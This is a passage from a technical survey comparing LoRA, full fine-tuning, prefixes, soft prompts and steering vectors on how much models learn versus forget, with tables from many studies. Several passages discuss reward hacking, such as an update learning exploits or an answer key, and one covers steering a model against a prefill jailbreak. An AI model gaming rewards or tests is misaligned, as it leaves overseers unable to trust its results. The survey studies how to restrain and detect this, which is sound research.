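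The team measured learning of code with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests, and learning of mathematics with 1,319 grade-school word problems. They measured performance on old tasks as the average accuracy on tests of everyday events, ambiguous pronouns and school science. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, with adapters on all the main matrices, and searched for a good learning rate for each method. They evaluated models after many amounts of training to produce a curve of learning against forgetting for each method.

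By the end of training on raw code, LoRA models had learned less than the fully fine-tuned model and forgotten less. The fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of the programming problems and scored 54.5% on old tasks. The LoRA model at rank 256 solved 22.4% and scored 61.7%, and the one at rank 16 solved 16.2% and scored 63.5%.

Comparing checkpoints that have learned about the same amount gives less consistent results. The table pairs rank-256 LoRA with full fine-tuning on each of the four datasets, with scores in percent.

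| Training data | Checkpoint | New task | Old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | LoRA, 20 billion tokens | 22.4 | 61.7 |
| Raw code | Full, 4 billion tokens | 21.8 | 59.9 |
| Raw math text | LoRA, 16 billion tokens | 20.3 | 62.0 |
| Raw math text | Full, 4 billion tokens | 22.4 | 62.9 |
| Programming questions | LoRA, 4 passes | 49.8 | 63.1 |
| Programming questions | Full, 8 passes | 49.7 | 44.6 |
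| Math word problems | LoRA, 4 passes | 62.5 | 59.9 |
| Math word problems | Full, 2 passes | 64.1 | 59.9 |

At the end of training on raw code, LoRA scored 7.2 points higher than full fine-tuning on old tasks, but the gap was only 1.8 points when the two were compared at points where they had learned the same amount. About three quarters of LoRA's apparent advantage therefore came from learning less, and a developer could have gotten that part by stopping full fine-tuning after a fifth of the data. On raw math text, full fine-tuning learned more than LoRA and forgot slightly less.

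The two methods are nearly tied on the math word problems. Full fine-tuning is ahead in the pair shown, but LoRA is ahead at an earlier stage. LoRA scored 60.7% on both the new task and the old ones after two passes, while full fine-tuning scored 60.4% and 59.8% after one. Biderman and colleagues read the curves as favoring full fine-tuning for mathematics and LoRA for code.

LoRA had a large advantage at equal learning only on the programming questions, where it led by 18.5 points. Stopping full fine-tuning early would not have closed the gap, because after a single pass it scored only 59.5% on old tasks, less than LoRA did after four. But LoRA also forgot more with longer training, and its score on old tasks fell from 63.1% after four passes to 51.7% after sixteen.

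The size of that advantage is uncertain because the team trained only one model per condition and chose learning rates by score on the new task, without regard to forgetting. In the learning-rate search on programming questions, two other rates brought full fine-tuning to at least 90% of its best score. If either was lower than the chosen rate, it might have led to much less forgetting with only slightly less learning.

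The team also compared LoRA with two standard ways of restraining full fine-tuning. Attention dropout randomly switches off parts of the attention calculation during training, and weight decay steadily shrinks the weights. On the programming questions, models trained with either technique learned and forgot about as much as models trained with ordinary full fine-tuning. The exception was that weight decay made the model worse in general after eight or more passes. LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as these models and forgot far less. This is a fairly weak test of LoRA, since both techniques aim to prevent overfitting and neither pulls the model back toward its starting weights.

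LoRA also preserved more variety in the model's answers than full fine-tuning did. In 50 attempts at each programming problem, the fully fine-tuned model wrote fewer distinct programs than the starting model, and the LoRA model fell in between. This count is crude because it treats two programs as different even if they differ only by a single space. Biderman and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that LoRA could replace the KL penalty because it preserves variety.

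LoRA and full fine-tuning performed similarly when trained on a mixed set of 326,000 chat, math, science and code examples. Every LoRA rank scored within one standard error of full fine-tuning on a conversation test, though the test has only 80 questions. Forgetting was mild. Full fine-tuning had forgotten less than LoRA after two passes through the data, and had forgotten the most only after six.

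### When LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning

LoRA does not always learn less. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two public datasets, one for following instructions and one of worked reasoning. It tested ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. It measured learning by the model's average prediction loss, which is less noisy than a benchmark with a few hundred questions.

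Loss fell at nearly the same rate with full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA, decreasing linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower-rank LoRA followed the same line at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. It kept improving, but gained less from each further step. Thinking Machines concludes that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on the small and medium datasets typical of instruction tuning, and falls behind when the data exceed the adapter's capacity.

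This result limits how much protection we can expect from low rank. An adapter with enough capacity for the whole dataset also learns any bad behavior in it. One with too little capacity learns less of everything, and these experiments give no evidence that bad behavior is the first thing it fails to learn.

Rank also has almost no effect early in training under the usual scaling, so a low rank does little to restrain a short run. BA is a sum of r rank-1 pieces, and multiplying it by α/r gives α times their average. At the first step every piece has the same expected change, so the expected change in the average does not depend on r. The learning curves for different ranks were so close at first that the researchers worried a bug was making the program ignore the rank setting.

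Biderman and colleagues used a different scaling, α = 2r, which fixes the factor at 2. By the same argument, their first step grows with rank at a given learning rate. Scores on the programming questions rose with rank from the first pass, and some of that increase may come from bigger steps rather than greater capacity. Bigger steps probably don't explain all of it, because at rank 256 this scaling beat two smaller values of α at every learning rate the team tried.

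Several other choices can make LoRA look like a weaker learner than it is:

- **Learning rate.** The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and Biderman and colleagues found a similar ratio. Using one rate for both methods will usually undertrain LoRA.
- **Layers.** Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. This held even when the two had nearly the same number of trained parameters (about 250 million against 240 million), and adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones brought no further gain.
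- **Batch size.** On a set of 10,000 examples, LoRA lost ground to full fine-tuning when each step averaged over many examples. Raising the rank did not help.

*LoRA Without Regret* did not measure forgetting, so it does not show whether LoRA still forgets less when it learns as much as full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that fit the new task equally well and found that LoRA lost less of its ability to predict general text, which is evidence for a real advantage. But at large learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Those LoRA runs had also added many "intruder dimensions" to the weight matrices, which are strong directions that the original matrices lacked.

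*Least but not Last* (2026) reports one set of experiments in which LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning on one dataset (6.6 points against 5.3) and less on another (0.4 points against 2.7). Both methods reached 92.9% accuracy on the first dataset, and LoRA was more accurate on the second (90.1% against 87.6%).

### Long training on raw text, and new facts

Low rank limits learning most when the training data contain a lot that the model does not already know. In the experiments on raw code, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the amount of data grew, and rank-256 LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to match the performance that full fine-tuning reached with 4 billion. Biderman and colleagues examined the weight changes from full fine-tuning on this data and found that their ranks were 10 to 100 times higher than those of typical LoRA adapters. They caution that a low-rank solution might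 still exist, since full fine-tuning could have found a high-rank solution even if a low-rank one was possible.

In a more controlled test using new facts, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much an adapter can memorize in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*. One dataset pairs invented names with phone numbers, so the model can't already know or infer the answers. The other contains false statements, such as that Paris is in Italy, which contradict what the model has learned. They trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on two models with 8 billion weights, using 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of facts.

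At each rank, accuracy held until the amount of information to store passed a limit, then dropped. Higher ranks had higher limits, but the limit grew proportionally less than the number of trained parameters, so low ranks stored the most per parameter. Adapters on early layers and on feed-forward layers generally stored more than adapters on late layers or on attention alone.

Back and colleagues then split 64,000 tokens of phone numbers among many small adapters with the same total number of parameters as one large adapter. When the right small adapter was always active, accuracy stayed high, even though the single large adapter could not store that much data. On a different dataset, made from recent research papers, software chose the adapter by comparing the question with the source texts. It chose wrongly often enough that a single adapter could do better.

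Adapters can memorize much less in practice than their parameter counts suggest. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 17 bits, and 20,000 tokens hold at most 340,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter on all the matrices of the 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million trained parameters. Low-rank adapters still failed to memorize loads in this range, which suggests that training did not use the available space well. The earlier estimate that a rank-1 adapter could hold an answer key of 180,000 entries assumed one bit per parameter, which is probably far too high for ordinary training. A low rank might therefore block memorization of smaller answer keys than that estimate implied.

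How much an adapter learns also depends heavily on how the training data present the facts. Back and colleagues trained adapters on the research papers and had a language model grade the answers to questions about them. The Llama model scored 3.2 on average after training on the raw text, 5.9 after training on 40 generated questions and answers instead, and 6.8 after training on the original text, summaries, rewrites and questions together. Adapters that seem full may therefore be able to learn more if the data state the same content in a form closer to the test.

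### Two experiments with opposite results

Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other on whether LoRA prevents forgetting. In Ashish Pandey's *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, LoRA cut average forgetting from 19.9% to 0.6%. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues found that LoRA caused as much forgetting as full fine-tuning.

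Pandey used BERT, an older and much smaller language model that classifies text instead of writing it. The model learned four tasks one after another: judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences are paraphrases, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a film review is positive. Forgetting on a task is the model's accuracy right after training on it minus its accuracy on the same task after training on the later ones. The reported figure is the average over the first three tasks and five runs with different random seeds.

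Adding back the accuracy each method lost to forgetting shows how much it had learned. Full fine-tuning forgot 19.9 points on three of the four tasks, so its final accuracy rises from 64.5% to about 79%. LoRA's rises from 59.5% to about 60%. Full fine-tuning had therefore learned much more, and it was still five points ahead after forgetting.

LoRA may have learned almost nothing, since always guessing the more common label would also average about 60% on these four validation sets. A longer run with six tasks is consistent with this. In that run, LoRA's accuracy on the paraphrase task fell by about 36 to 37 points. About 68% of the sentence pairs in that task's validation set are paraphrases, so a model that switched from always answering yes to always answering no would lose about 37 points.

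The learning rate is a likely cause. Pandey used the same rate, 0.00002, for both methods, although LoRA usually needs about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning. Pandey also used rank-8 adapters on only two of the attention matrices.

Pandey concludes that LoRA reduces forgetting mainly because it keeps the original model frozen, and the paper's other experiments suggest that low rank was not the cause. Freezing all of BERT and training only the small classifier on top gave 3.1% forgetting, close to the 2.6% for LoRA in the same set of runs. Training the last two layers in full gave 14.8%. In another comparison, Pandey tested elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that earlier tasks depend on most. It forgot 15.5%, far more than LoRA, but ended with the highest average accuracy of the three methods, 67.0%. Those runs used different random seeds, so the comparison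 is rough.

Yang and colleagues compared the methods at equal amounts of learning. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B multiple-choice questions from four collections on general knowledge, medicine, school science and common sense. They trained the model on the questions it had answered wrongly, then counted how many of these it now got right and how many of the others it now got wrong.

| Question set | Learned, full | Learned, LoRA | Forgot, full | Forgot, LoRA |
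|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 168 | 168 | 188 | 176 |
| Medicine | 191 | 193 | 264 | 286 |
| School science | 104 | 104 | 88 | 79 |
| Common sense | 86 | 86 | 163 | 164 |
| Total | 549 | 551 | 703 | 705 |

The match is close enough to rule out a large advantage for LoRA in this setting. Both methods forgot more answers than they learned. To make LoRA learn as much as full fine-tuning, the team gave it a learning rate of 0.00001, at least fifty times the rates for full fine-tuning. Choosing the rate this way removes the effect that probably produced most of LoRA's advantage in Pandey's runs.

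The setting is unusual for a language model, however. Yang and colleagues used plain gradient descent and put rank-16 adapters only on the attention layers. When they fully fine-tuned the same model with Adam, the standard kind of optimizer, it learned 1,937 of the 1,978 questions, three and a half times as many as with gradient descent, and forgot 695, about the same number as before. They did not report LoRA with Adam. The optimizer made far more difference here than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning, and the two methods might differ more under a better optimizer.

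The studies also differ in the kind of old knowledge they tested. Yang and colleagues used old questions from the same collections as the new ones, in the same format, so nearly any change that affects how the model picks an option could affect both. Biderman and colleagues used old tasks that had little in common with programming. In Pandey's experiment, each new task differed from the last and risked overwriting the features that earlier tasks relied on. A LoRA adapter could protect abilities unrelated to the training data without protecting closely related ones, though none of these studies tested this directly.

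LoRA also preserves the original model less well over a long sequence of tasks than over a single task. In Pandey's six-task run, average forgetting rose to 5.6%, mostly because of the collapse on paraphrases. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, trained a larger model on seven tasks in a row. With LoRA, the model's internal activations on general math and code inputs moved further from the original with each task. When Wu instead trained only a table in which the model looks up short sequences of tokens, the activations shifted on the first task but hardly moved after that, and the model could still solve every general programming problem it had solved before. But it learned new tasks less well than with LoRA, and later tasks interfered with earlier ones about as much.

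### Learning rate as a rival explanation

Some of the apparent effect of low rank may instead come from the learning rate. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how much a model can forget in one training step. Let η be the learning rate and L the loss on the current batch of examples.

One step moves the weights by η times the gradient. If the network is smooth and its weights stay bounded, the log probability of any old answer changes by at most a constant times that distance, plus a smaller term. The size of the gradient depends on how far the model's probabilities are from the target ones, and a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits that gap to √(2L). So

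forgetting in one step ≤ C₁η√L + C₂η²L,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The limit is loosest when the loss is high, which is usually early in training. An ordinary schedule reaches its highest learning rate after a short warm-up, when the loss is often still high.

Prashant and colleagues therefore set η = κ/√L, with κ a constant, to hold the first term steady. The learning rate at a loss of 4 is half the rate at a loss of 1. Their method, called FINCH, smooths the loss over recent batches, caps the rate, and leaves every weight free to change. The evidence for it has to come from experiments, because the bound is only an upper limit and applies to plain gradient descent, while the experiments used a variant of Adam.

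In one experiment, the models were trained on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The table gives their accuracy on questions about these authors and the average change, in points, on four general benchmarks. Accuracy started at about 53%.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, old tasks | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
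| Full, low fixed rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| Full, penalty for leaving starting weights | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| Full, FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

At nearly equal learning, LoRA reduced forgetting of old tasks by 2.2 points in one model and 3.7 in the other, while FINCH reduced it by 9.7 and 7.8. A penalty that pulls the weights back toward their starting values, which is a more relevant comparison than dropout, did better than LoRA on one model and worse on the other. A low fixed learning rate prevented most of the forgetting but also about half of the learning, much as stopping early would. FINCH did not sacrifice learning in this way, so the timing of the small steps seems to matter as well as their size.

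LoRA did worse than ordinary full fine-tuning on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions. Qwen3-4B lost 16.4 points with LoRA, 13.9 with ordinary full fine-tuning and 2.6 with FINCH.

The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to LoRA. Prashant and colleagues tried four learning rates for it, from 0.0002 to 0.2, and only the lowest is within the range that Biderman and colleagues recommend. They also kept the checkpoint with the best score on the new task, regardless of how much it had forgotten. A finer search at low rates might have found a better LoRA model. Even so, a schedule that restricts no weights outperformed LoRA here, so it is hard to attribute any protection LoRA gives to the number of trained parameters.

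### Adding a penalty or a limit to LoRA

If low rank prevented forgetting by itself, there would be nothing left for an extra safeguard to fix. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that plain LoRA improved on the new task but lost a substantial amount of accuracy on the tasks that the researchers wanted to preserve. Their method, LaLoRA, adds a penalty to the training loss. In simplified form, if w is the list of adapter weights and μ is their reference value, the penalty is

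λ(w − μ)ᵀP(w − μ).

The matrix P measures how sharply the loss on old tasks rises when each weight moves. LaLoRA estimates P from sample data that stand in for the old tasks, using a Laplace approximation, which treats the old loss as quadratic around the starting weights. The simplest version keeps one sensitivity value for each weight and ignores interactions between weights. Replacing P with the identity matrix gives an ordinary penalty on the size of the update, which treats every weight as equally sensitive.

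The simplest version preserved about 4 percentage points more accuracy on old tasks than plain LoRA. A stronger penalty (larger λ) reduced forgetting further but made the model learn less or more slowly. Sample data that covered the old tasks more broadly gave better protection, so the method depends on knowing roughly which abilities to keep.

Another approach is to limit the size of the adapter's product, as the norm-bounded versions of LoRA described earlier do. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to think this could help. It studies a simplified attention model in which tokens behave like interacting particles and LoRA slightly changes the forces between them. The model appears to switch from remembering to forgetting when the norm of the change passes a threshold, and a second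 switch depends on the number of layers. If real models behave similarly, a cap just below the threshold would prevent most forgetting, while a low rank with no cap would not. Experiments on real models showed the predicted trends, but the theory covers only the simplified model.

Changing which part of a matrix the adapter trains can also reduce forgetting. *Least but not Last* splits each weight matrix into components ordered from strongest to weakest, and trains a group of them. On the dataset where plain LoRA forgot 6.6 points, training the strongest components led to 4.6 points of forgetting, and training a group from the middle led to about 2.1. Accuracy was slightly higher with the middle group, at 93.7% against 93.3%.

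Yang and colleagues propose checking, for each weight, whether the update that would help with the new questions would also hurt on the old ones, and freezing the weight if so. This still leaves many weights trainable, between 42% and 50% of them in Qwen2.5-1.5B, or hundreds of millions. When the check used all the old questions, the model learned 671 new answers and forgot none, whereas with LoRA it learned 551 and forgot 705. When the check used only some of the old questions, the method still cut forgetting on the rest by 59% to 82% compared with full fine-tuning.

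## Supervised training experiments with prefixes, soft prompts and steering vectors

Training prefixes, soft prompts or steering vectors does not change the model's weight matrices, so it restricts what the model can learn much more than LoRA does. This might protect old abilities better, or it might only make the model learn less.

### What a prefix can change

At each token i, an attention layer divides its attention among the tokens it can see. Call the share that goes to token j A(i,j), with the shares adding up to one. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what happens when training puts a single vector s in front of the input. The prefix takes a share p(i), and every other share shrinks by the same factor:

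A′(i,j) = (1 − p(i)) · A(i,j)

Suppose three input tokens originally get 60%, 30% and 10% of the attention. If the prefix takes half the attention, they get 30%, 15% and 5%, and the first token still gets twice as much as the second. No choice of s can change that ratio, but full fine-tuning can change it freely.

The layer's output changes in an equally simple way. If t(i) is the original output and V is the frozen matrix that computes values, the new output is

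t′(i) = (1 − p(i)) · t(i) + p(i) · Vs.

The vector Vs is the same for every input, so the prefix acts much like a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. A prefix of n vectors can push the output in up to n directions. Petrov and colleagues found that, in practice, the model split attention among the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input, so the extra directions in longer prefixes went largely unused.

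These formulas hold for one layer with a fixed input. In a deeper model, a prefix in one layer changes the next layer's input and can therefore change that layer's attention. Petrov and colleagues argue that this indirect influence is still much weaker than training the attention matrices. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) disputes how much this limit explains prefix tuning's weaker performance. It found that prefixes substantially change attention patterns in large language models, yet prefix tuning still performs worse than LoRA.

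Their explanation relies on the share p(i). A prefix that is long relative to the input takes so much attention that little is left for the input, while a long input leaves the prefix with little influence. They therefore moved the trained component outside the attention calculation, where it no longer competes with the input. With few training examples, this version beat ordinary prefix tuning by an average of 29.4 percentage points and LoRA by 8.1.

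### Known skills and new ones

Petrov and colleagues tested how the restriction affects learning by training small transformers on lists of digits. A one-layer model that had learned to sort in ascending order attended to the smallest digits first. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but training a one-vector prefix gave 0%.

A prefix worked well when the model already had the skill. Another model learned from an equal mix of four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. The input didn't show which task to do, so the model got each right about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on that task to 90–98%.

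Prefixes could also combine skills. In a deeper model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix reached 93% accuracy on sorting in ascending order and then adding one, a task the model had not been trained on, but only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs in the list. A rank-1 LoRA adapter on a four-layer model learned this counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters scored 0%, so the failure comes from where the parameters are placed.

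*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from probability theory. It treats a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor that assigns a probability to each of its training tasks. A prompt provides evidence about which task applies, so it helps only if pretraining covered a suitable task. Other tasks require changing the weights.

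Proofs that the right prompt can make a transformer compute almost any function seem to contradict this, but they rely on specially chosen weights. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) points out that training is not guaranteed to find such weights. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that there is a transformer that prompts can adapt to any reasonably smooth function. It also proves that, for a given single layer, there are datasets that no prompt of any length can make it memorize.

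Large models can, however, learn new facts from a prefix. *Cartridges* (2025) trained prefixes on documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, using conversations that the model generated about each document. On questions about medical records and research papers, a model with the trained prefix could match one that had the whole document in its context, while using far less memory. Large models can already look things up in their context, so the prefix probably only has to supply the content, not teach a new skill.

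This suggests that a prefix would struggle to learn an exploit that needs a kind of computation the model has never learned, but could still bring out hacks the model already knows. A long enough prefix could probably also store an answer key. Petrov and colleagues similarly take adversarial prompts as a sign that safety training hides unwanted skills without removing them.

### Forgetting under prompt tuning

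In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation*, Vu, Barua and colleagues (2022) compared soft prompts with full fine-tuning on mT5, an older family of multilingual models. They trained each model to summarize English articles, then had it summarize articles in other languages, each in the article's own language. A model that has forgotten how to write Russian tends to summarize a Russian article in English.

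Soft prompts and full fine-tuning both caused forgetting, but full fine-tuning caused more. In the largest model, with 13 billion weights, the output was in Russian 84.4% of the time with a soft prompt and 57.5% with full fine-tuning. On Thai, the soft prompt scored 37.4 for overlap with reference summaries, compared with 30.1 for full fine-tuning. Model size mattered at least as much as the method, since the smallest model's output was in Russian only 10.1% of the time with a soft prompt and never with full fine-tuning.

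The soft prompt was far worse at summarizing English, so some of its advantage may come from having learned less. Simply stopping full fine-tuning early would probably not have removed all of that advantage. Vu and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps and reported the best one for each language, and by the first checkpoint the fully fine-tuned model was already producing a lot of English for Russian and Thai articles. A lower learning rate or an even shorter run might still have narrowed the gap.

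Vu and colleagues varied the length of soft prompts and found the same trade-off between learning and forgetting. Increasing the length from 1 vector to 10 raised the largest model's Thai score by 4.8 points, though it wrote in Thai less often (down 8 points). Increasing it to 100 vectors lowered both. Longer training also led to more unwanted English. Mixing in a small amount of unlabeled text in other languages greatly reduced forgetting where it was severe, without restricting the update further.

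*Cartridges* later compared prefixes with LoRA adapters that take up the same amount of memory, using Llama models. It measured old abilities with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects. As the prefix grew from 0.15 gigabytes to about one gigabyte, MMLU accuracy fell only from 54.7% to 54.3%. With LoRA, it fell to 45.3%. The best prefix also answered 55.6% of the questions about the medical records correctly, compared with 47.3% for the best LoRA adapter, so the prefix's smaller loss of old abilities can't be explained by it having learned less.

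One weakness of this result is that LoRA's accuracy on the medical questions fell at the largest sizes, possibly because those runs were poorly tuned. Another is that the paper gives LoRA's initial MMLU accuracy as 54.7% in one place and 60.0% in another. If the higher figure belongs to the smallest adapter, that adapter preserved more general knowledge than the prefixes did. A one-gigabyte prefix is also not a small update, since it contains about half a billion trained numbers at two bytes each.

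### How well steering vectors install a concept

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a small update could make Gemma models work a given concept, such as apple trees, into answers to unrelated questions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for using the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low.

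The table gives the scores after ordinary supervised training. The steering vector acts at one layer, while LoRA and LoReFT (the form of ReFT described earlier) have rank 4 and act at four layers. The prompt column gives the scores from simply asking for the concept in words.

| Model | Prompt | Steering vector | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights, concept set A | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
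| 2 billion weights, concept set B | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 9 billion weights, concept set A | 1.08 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 9 billion weights, concept set B | 1.07 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 12 billion weights | 1.49 | 1.22 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 27 billion weights | 1.55 | 1.23 | 0.97 | 0.13 |

The vector did worst of the three trained methods on the smallest model and best on the two largest. A new objective that trains the model to prefer answers with the concept over answers without it raised most of the scores, but the broad pattern remained.

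These results don't establish that tighter restrictions work better in larger models. Wu and colleagues say that a more thorough search of training settings might improve LoRA and LoReFT. LoReFT also edits only the prompt tokens, so its influence may have faded over the longer answers allowed for the two largest models (up to 768 tokens, against 128 for the others). The task also suits a vector well, because the models can already write about apple trees and the vector only has to make them do so. On the three larger models, asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than any of the trained methods.

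### What steering costs in general ability

Stronger steering has more effect on the target behavior but usually does more damage elsewhere. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) measured this on Llama-2-7b-chat in *Steering Without Side Effects*. They computed a vector from the difference between activations on safe and unsafe answers, and added it at increasing strengths to make the model refuse harmful requests. One attack they tested starts a harmful answer and leaves the model to finish it. They measured general ability with MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10.

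| Method | Attack success | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 92% | 6.53 |
| Vector, strength 0.25 | 88% | 6.24 |
| Vector, strength 0.5 | 86% | 6.05 |
| Vector, strength 0.75 | 74% | 4.67 |
| LoRA trained on safe and unsafe answers | 78% | 6.43 |

LoRA, the less restrictive method, offered a better trade-off here than the strongest steering vector. It gave most of the same protection and lowered the MT-Bench score by only about a twentieth as much.

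Stickland and colleagues reduced the damage by first training the model to tolerate steering. They trained a LoRA adapter to minimize the KL divergence between the steered model and the original on harmless requests. At the strongest setting, the MT-Bench score then fell only to 5.17, and attack success was still 74%.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) more broadly compares 23 methods on two Gemma models. The table shows some of the results on the smaller model, with each method at the strength that gave it the best overall score. All three columns use scales from 0 to 2.

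| Method | Gain in use of concept | Loss in relevance to the question | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Vector from averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

LoReFT used the concept slightly more than full fine-tuning did and lost less relevance. This is only weak evidence that a restriction can improve the trade-off, because the full fine-tuning figures cover 13 concepts, against 50 for the other methods. The trained steering vector did worse than LoRA in every column, so restricting the update further did not help. When Yang, Jiang and colleagues combined eleven kinds of side effect, including losses in knowledge, mathematics and safety, any steering method that had more effect than prompting also caused more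 damage.

Multiple-choice tests often show less damage from steering than this. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that accuracy on MMLU and on a trivia test typically changed by less than 5%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that one method kept Llama-3.3-70B within about 3 points of its original MMLU score. Another method lost 16 points when steering toward honesty because it also steered harmless text that needed no correction. Steering strength explains part of the variation. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found that MMLU accuracy always fell eventually as strength increased. Open-ended answers may suffer more than multiple-choice ones because a small disturbance at each token can build up over a long response.

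Side effects are also hard to predict from the steering vector. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviors affected the others in three models. Side effects were common, and the similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in how strongly steering one behavior affected the other.

### Recoverable abilities and retained abilities

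In an experiment by Petrov and colleagues with four tasks on digits, a prefix trained for one task cut accuracy on the other three from about 25% to between 0% and 1% while it was in use. They write that prefixes and prompts "will not destroy pretrained skills", which is true in the sense that the skills can be recovered. Deleting the prefix restores the original model exactly, and a different prefix could bring out each of the skills.

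A model can lose much of its general ability while a prefix is active, even though its original weights are unchanged. In some *Cartridges* runs that also trained the first position of the prefix, accuracy dropped below 30% at one point in training on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

A developer can remove an unmerged LoRA adapter as easily as a prefix or steering vector, and can undo full fine-tuning by keeping a copy of the original model. Prefixes and vectors mainly reduce the overhead of switching, which lets a developer use them selectively. Stickland and colleagues applied their vector only when a separate classifier flagged a request as unsafe. One classifier labeled every MT-Bench question safe, so steering did not lower the score on that test, but the model became slightly easier to attack.

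Full fine-tuning can also hide an ability without erasing it. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites earlier work which found that fine-tuning skews how the model infers the task but leaves the underlying capability in place. A lower test score therefore doesn't show whether an ability is gone, whichever training method caused it.

Being able to remove an update helps against reward hacking only after someone has noticed the hack. Deleting a prefix or vector that encodes a hack, whether learned from examples or through RL, restores the model's original behavior but also removes whatever the update taught the model about the real task.

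## Measurements inside models: what predicts forgetting, and how small and full updates differ

Test scores measure how much a model has forgotten but don't explain why. Researchers have therefore compared the weights and output probabilities of tuned models with those of their starting models. If a measurable change reliably accompanies forgetting, researchers can then test whether small updates produce less of that change for the same amount of learning.

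### Singular values and intruder dimensions

Singular value decomposition rewrites a weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the input points along a direction v, multiplies that by a number σ (the singular value), and outputs the result along a direction u. The v directions are at right angles to one another, as are the u directions, and the pieces are ordered from largest σ to smallest. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate of its input and leaves the second unchanged has singular values 3 and 1. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, and the number of nonzero singular values is the rank.

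*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* compares these directions (the singular vectors) before and after fine-tuning using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. An intruder dimension is a singular vector of the tuned matrix whose similarity to every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold. Such a vector can exist even though the original singular vectors span the whole space, because a vector spread evenly over 4,096 of them has a similarity of only 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, to each.

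The researchers looked for intruders among the ten strongest directions of each matrix. They examined the Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on mathematics and code, and they trained RoBERTa, a small text classifier, themselves. Full fine-tuning produced almost no intruders. LoRA produced them in Llama at ranks up to 256, but a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none.

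Low rank seems to encourage intruders because it concentrates an update in few directions. A random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with entries of typical size 0.02 has a largest singular value of about 2.6. If we add a rank-1 update with a Frobenius norm of 5, its only nonzero singular value is also 5, so its direction becomes the strongest in the updated matrix. A random full-rank update with the same norm is spread over 4,096 directions, and its largest singular value is only about 0.16. Trained matrices have stronger leading directions than random ones, so a real intruder would need a larger update.

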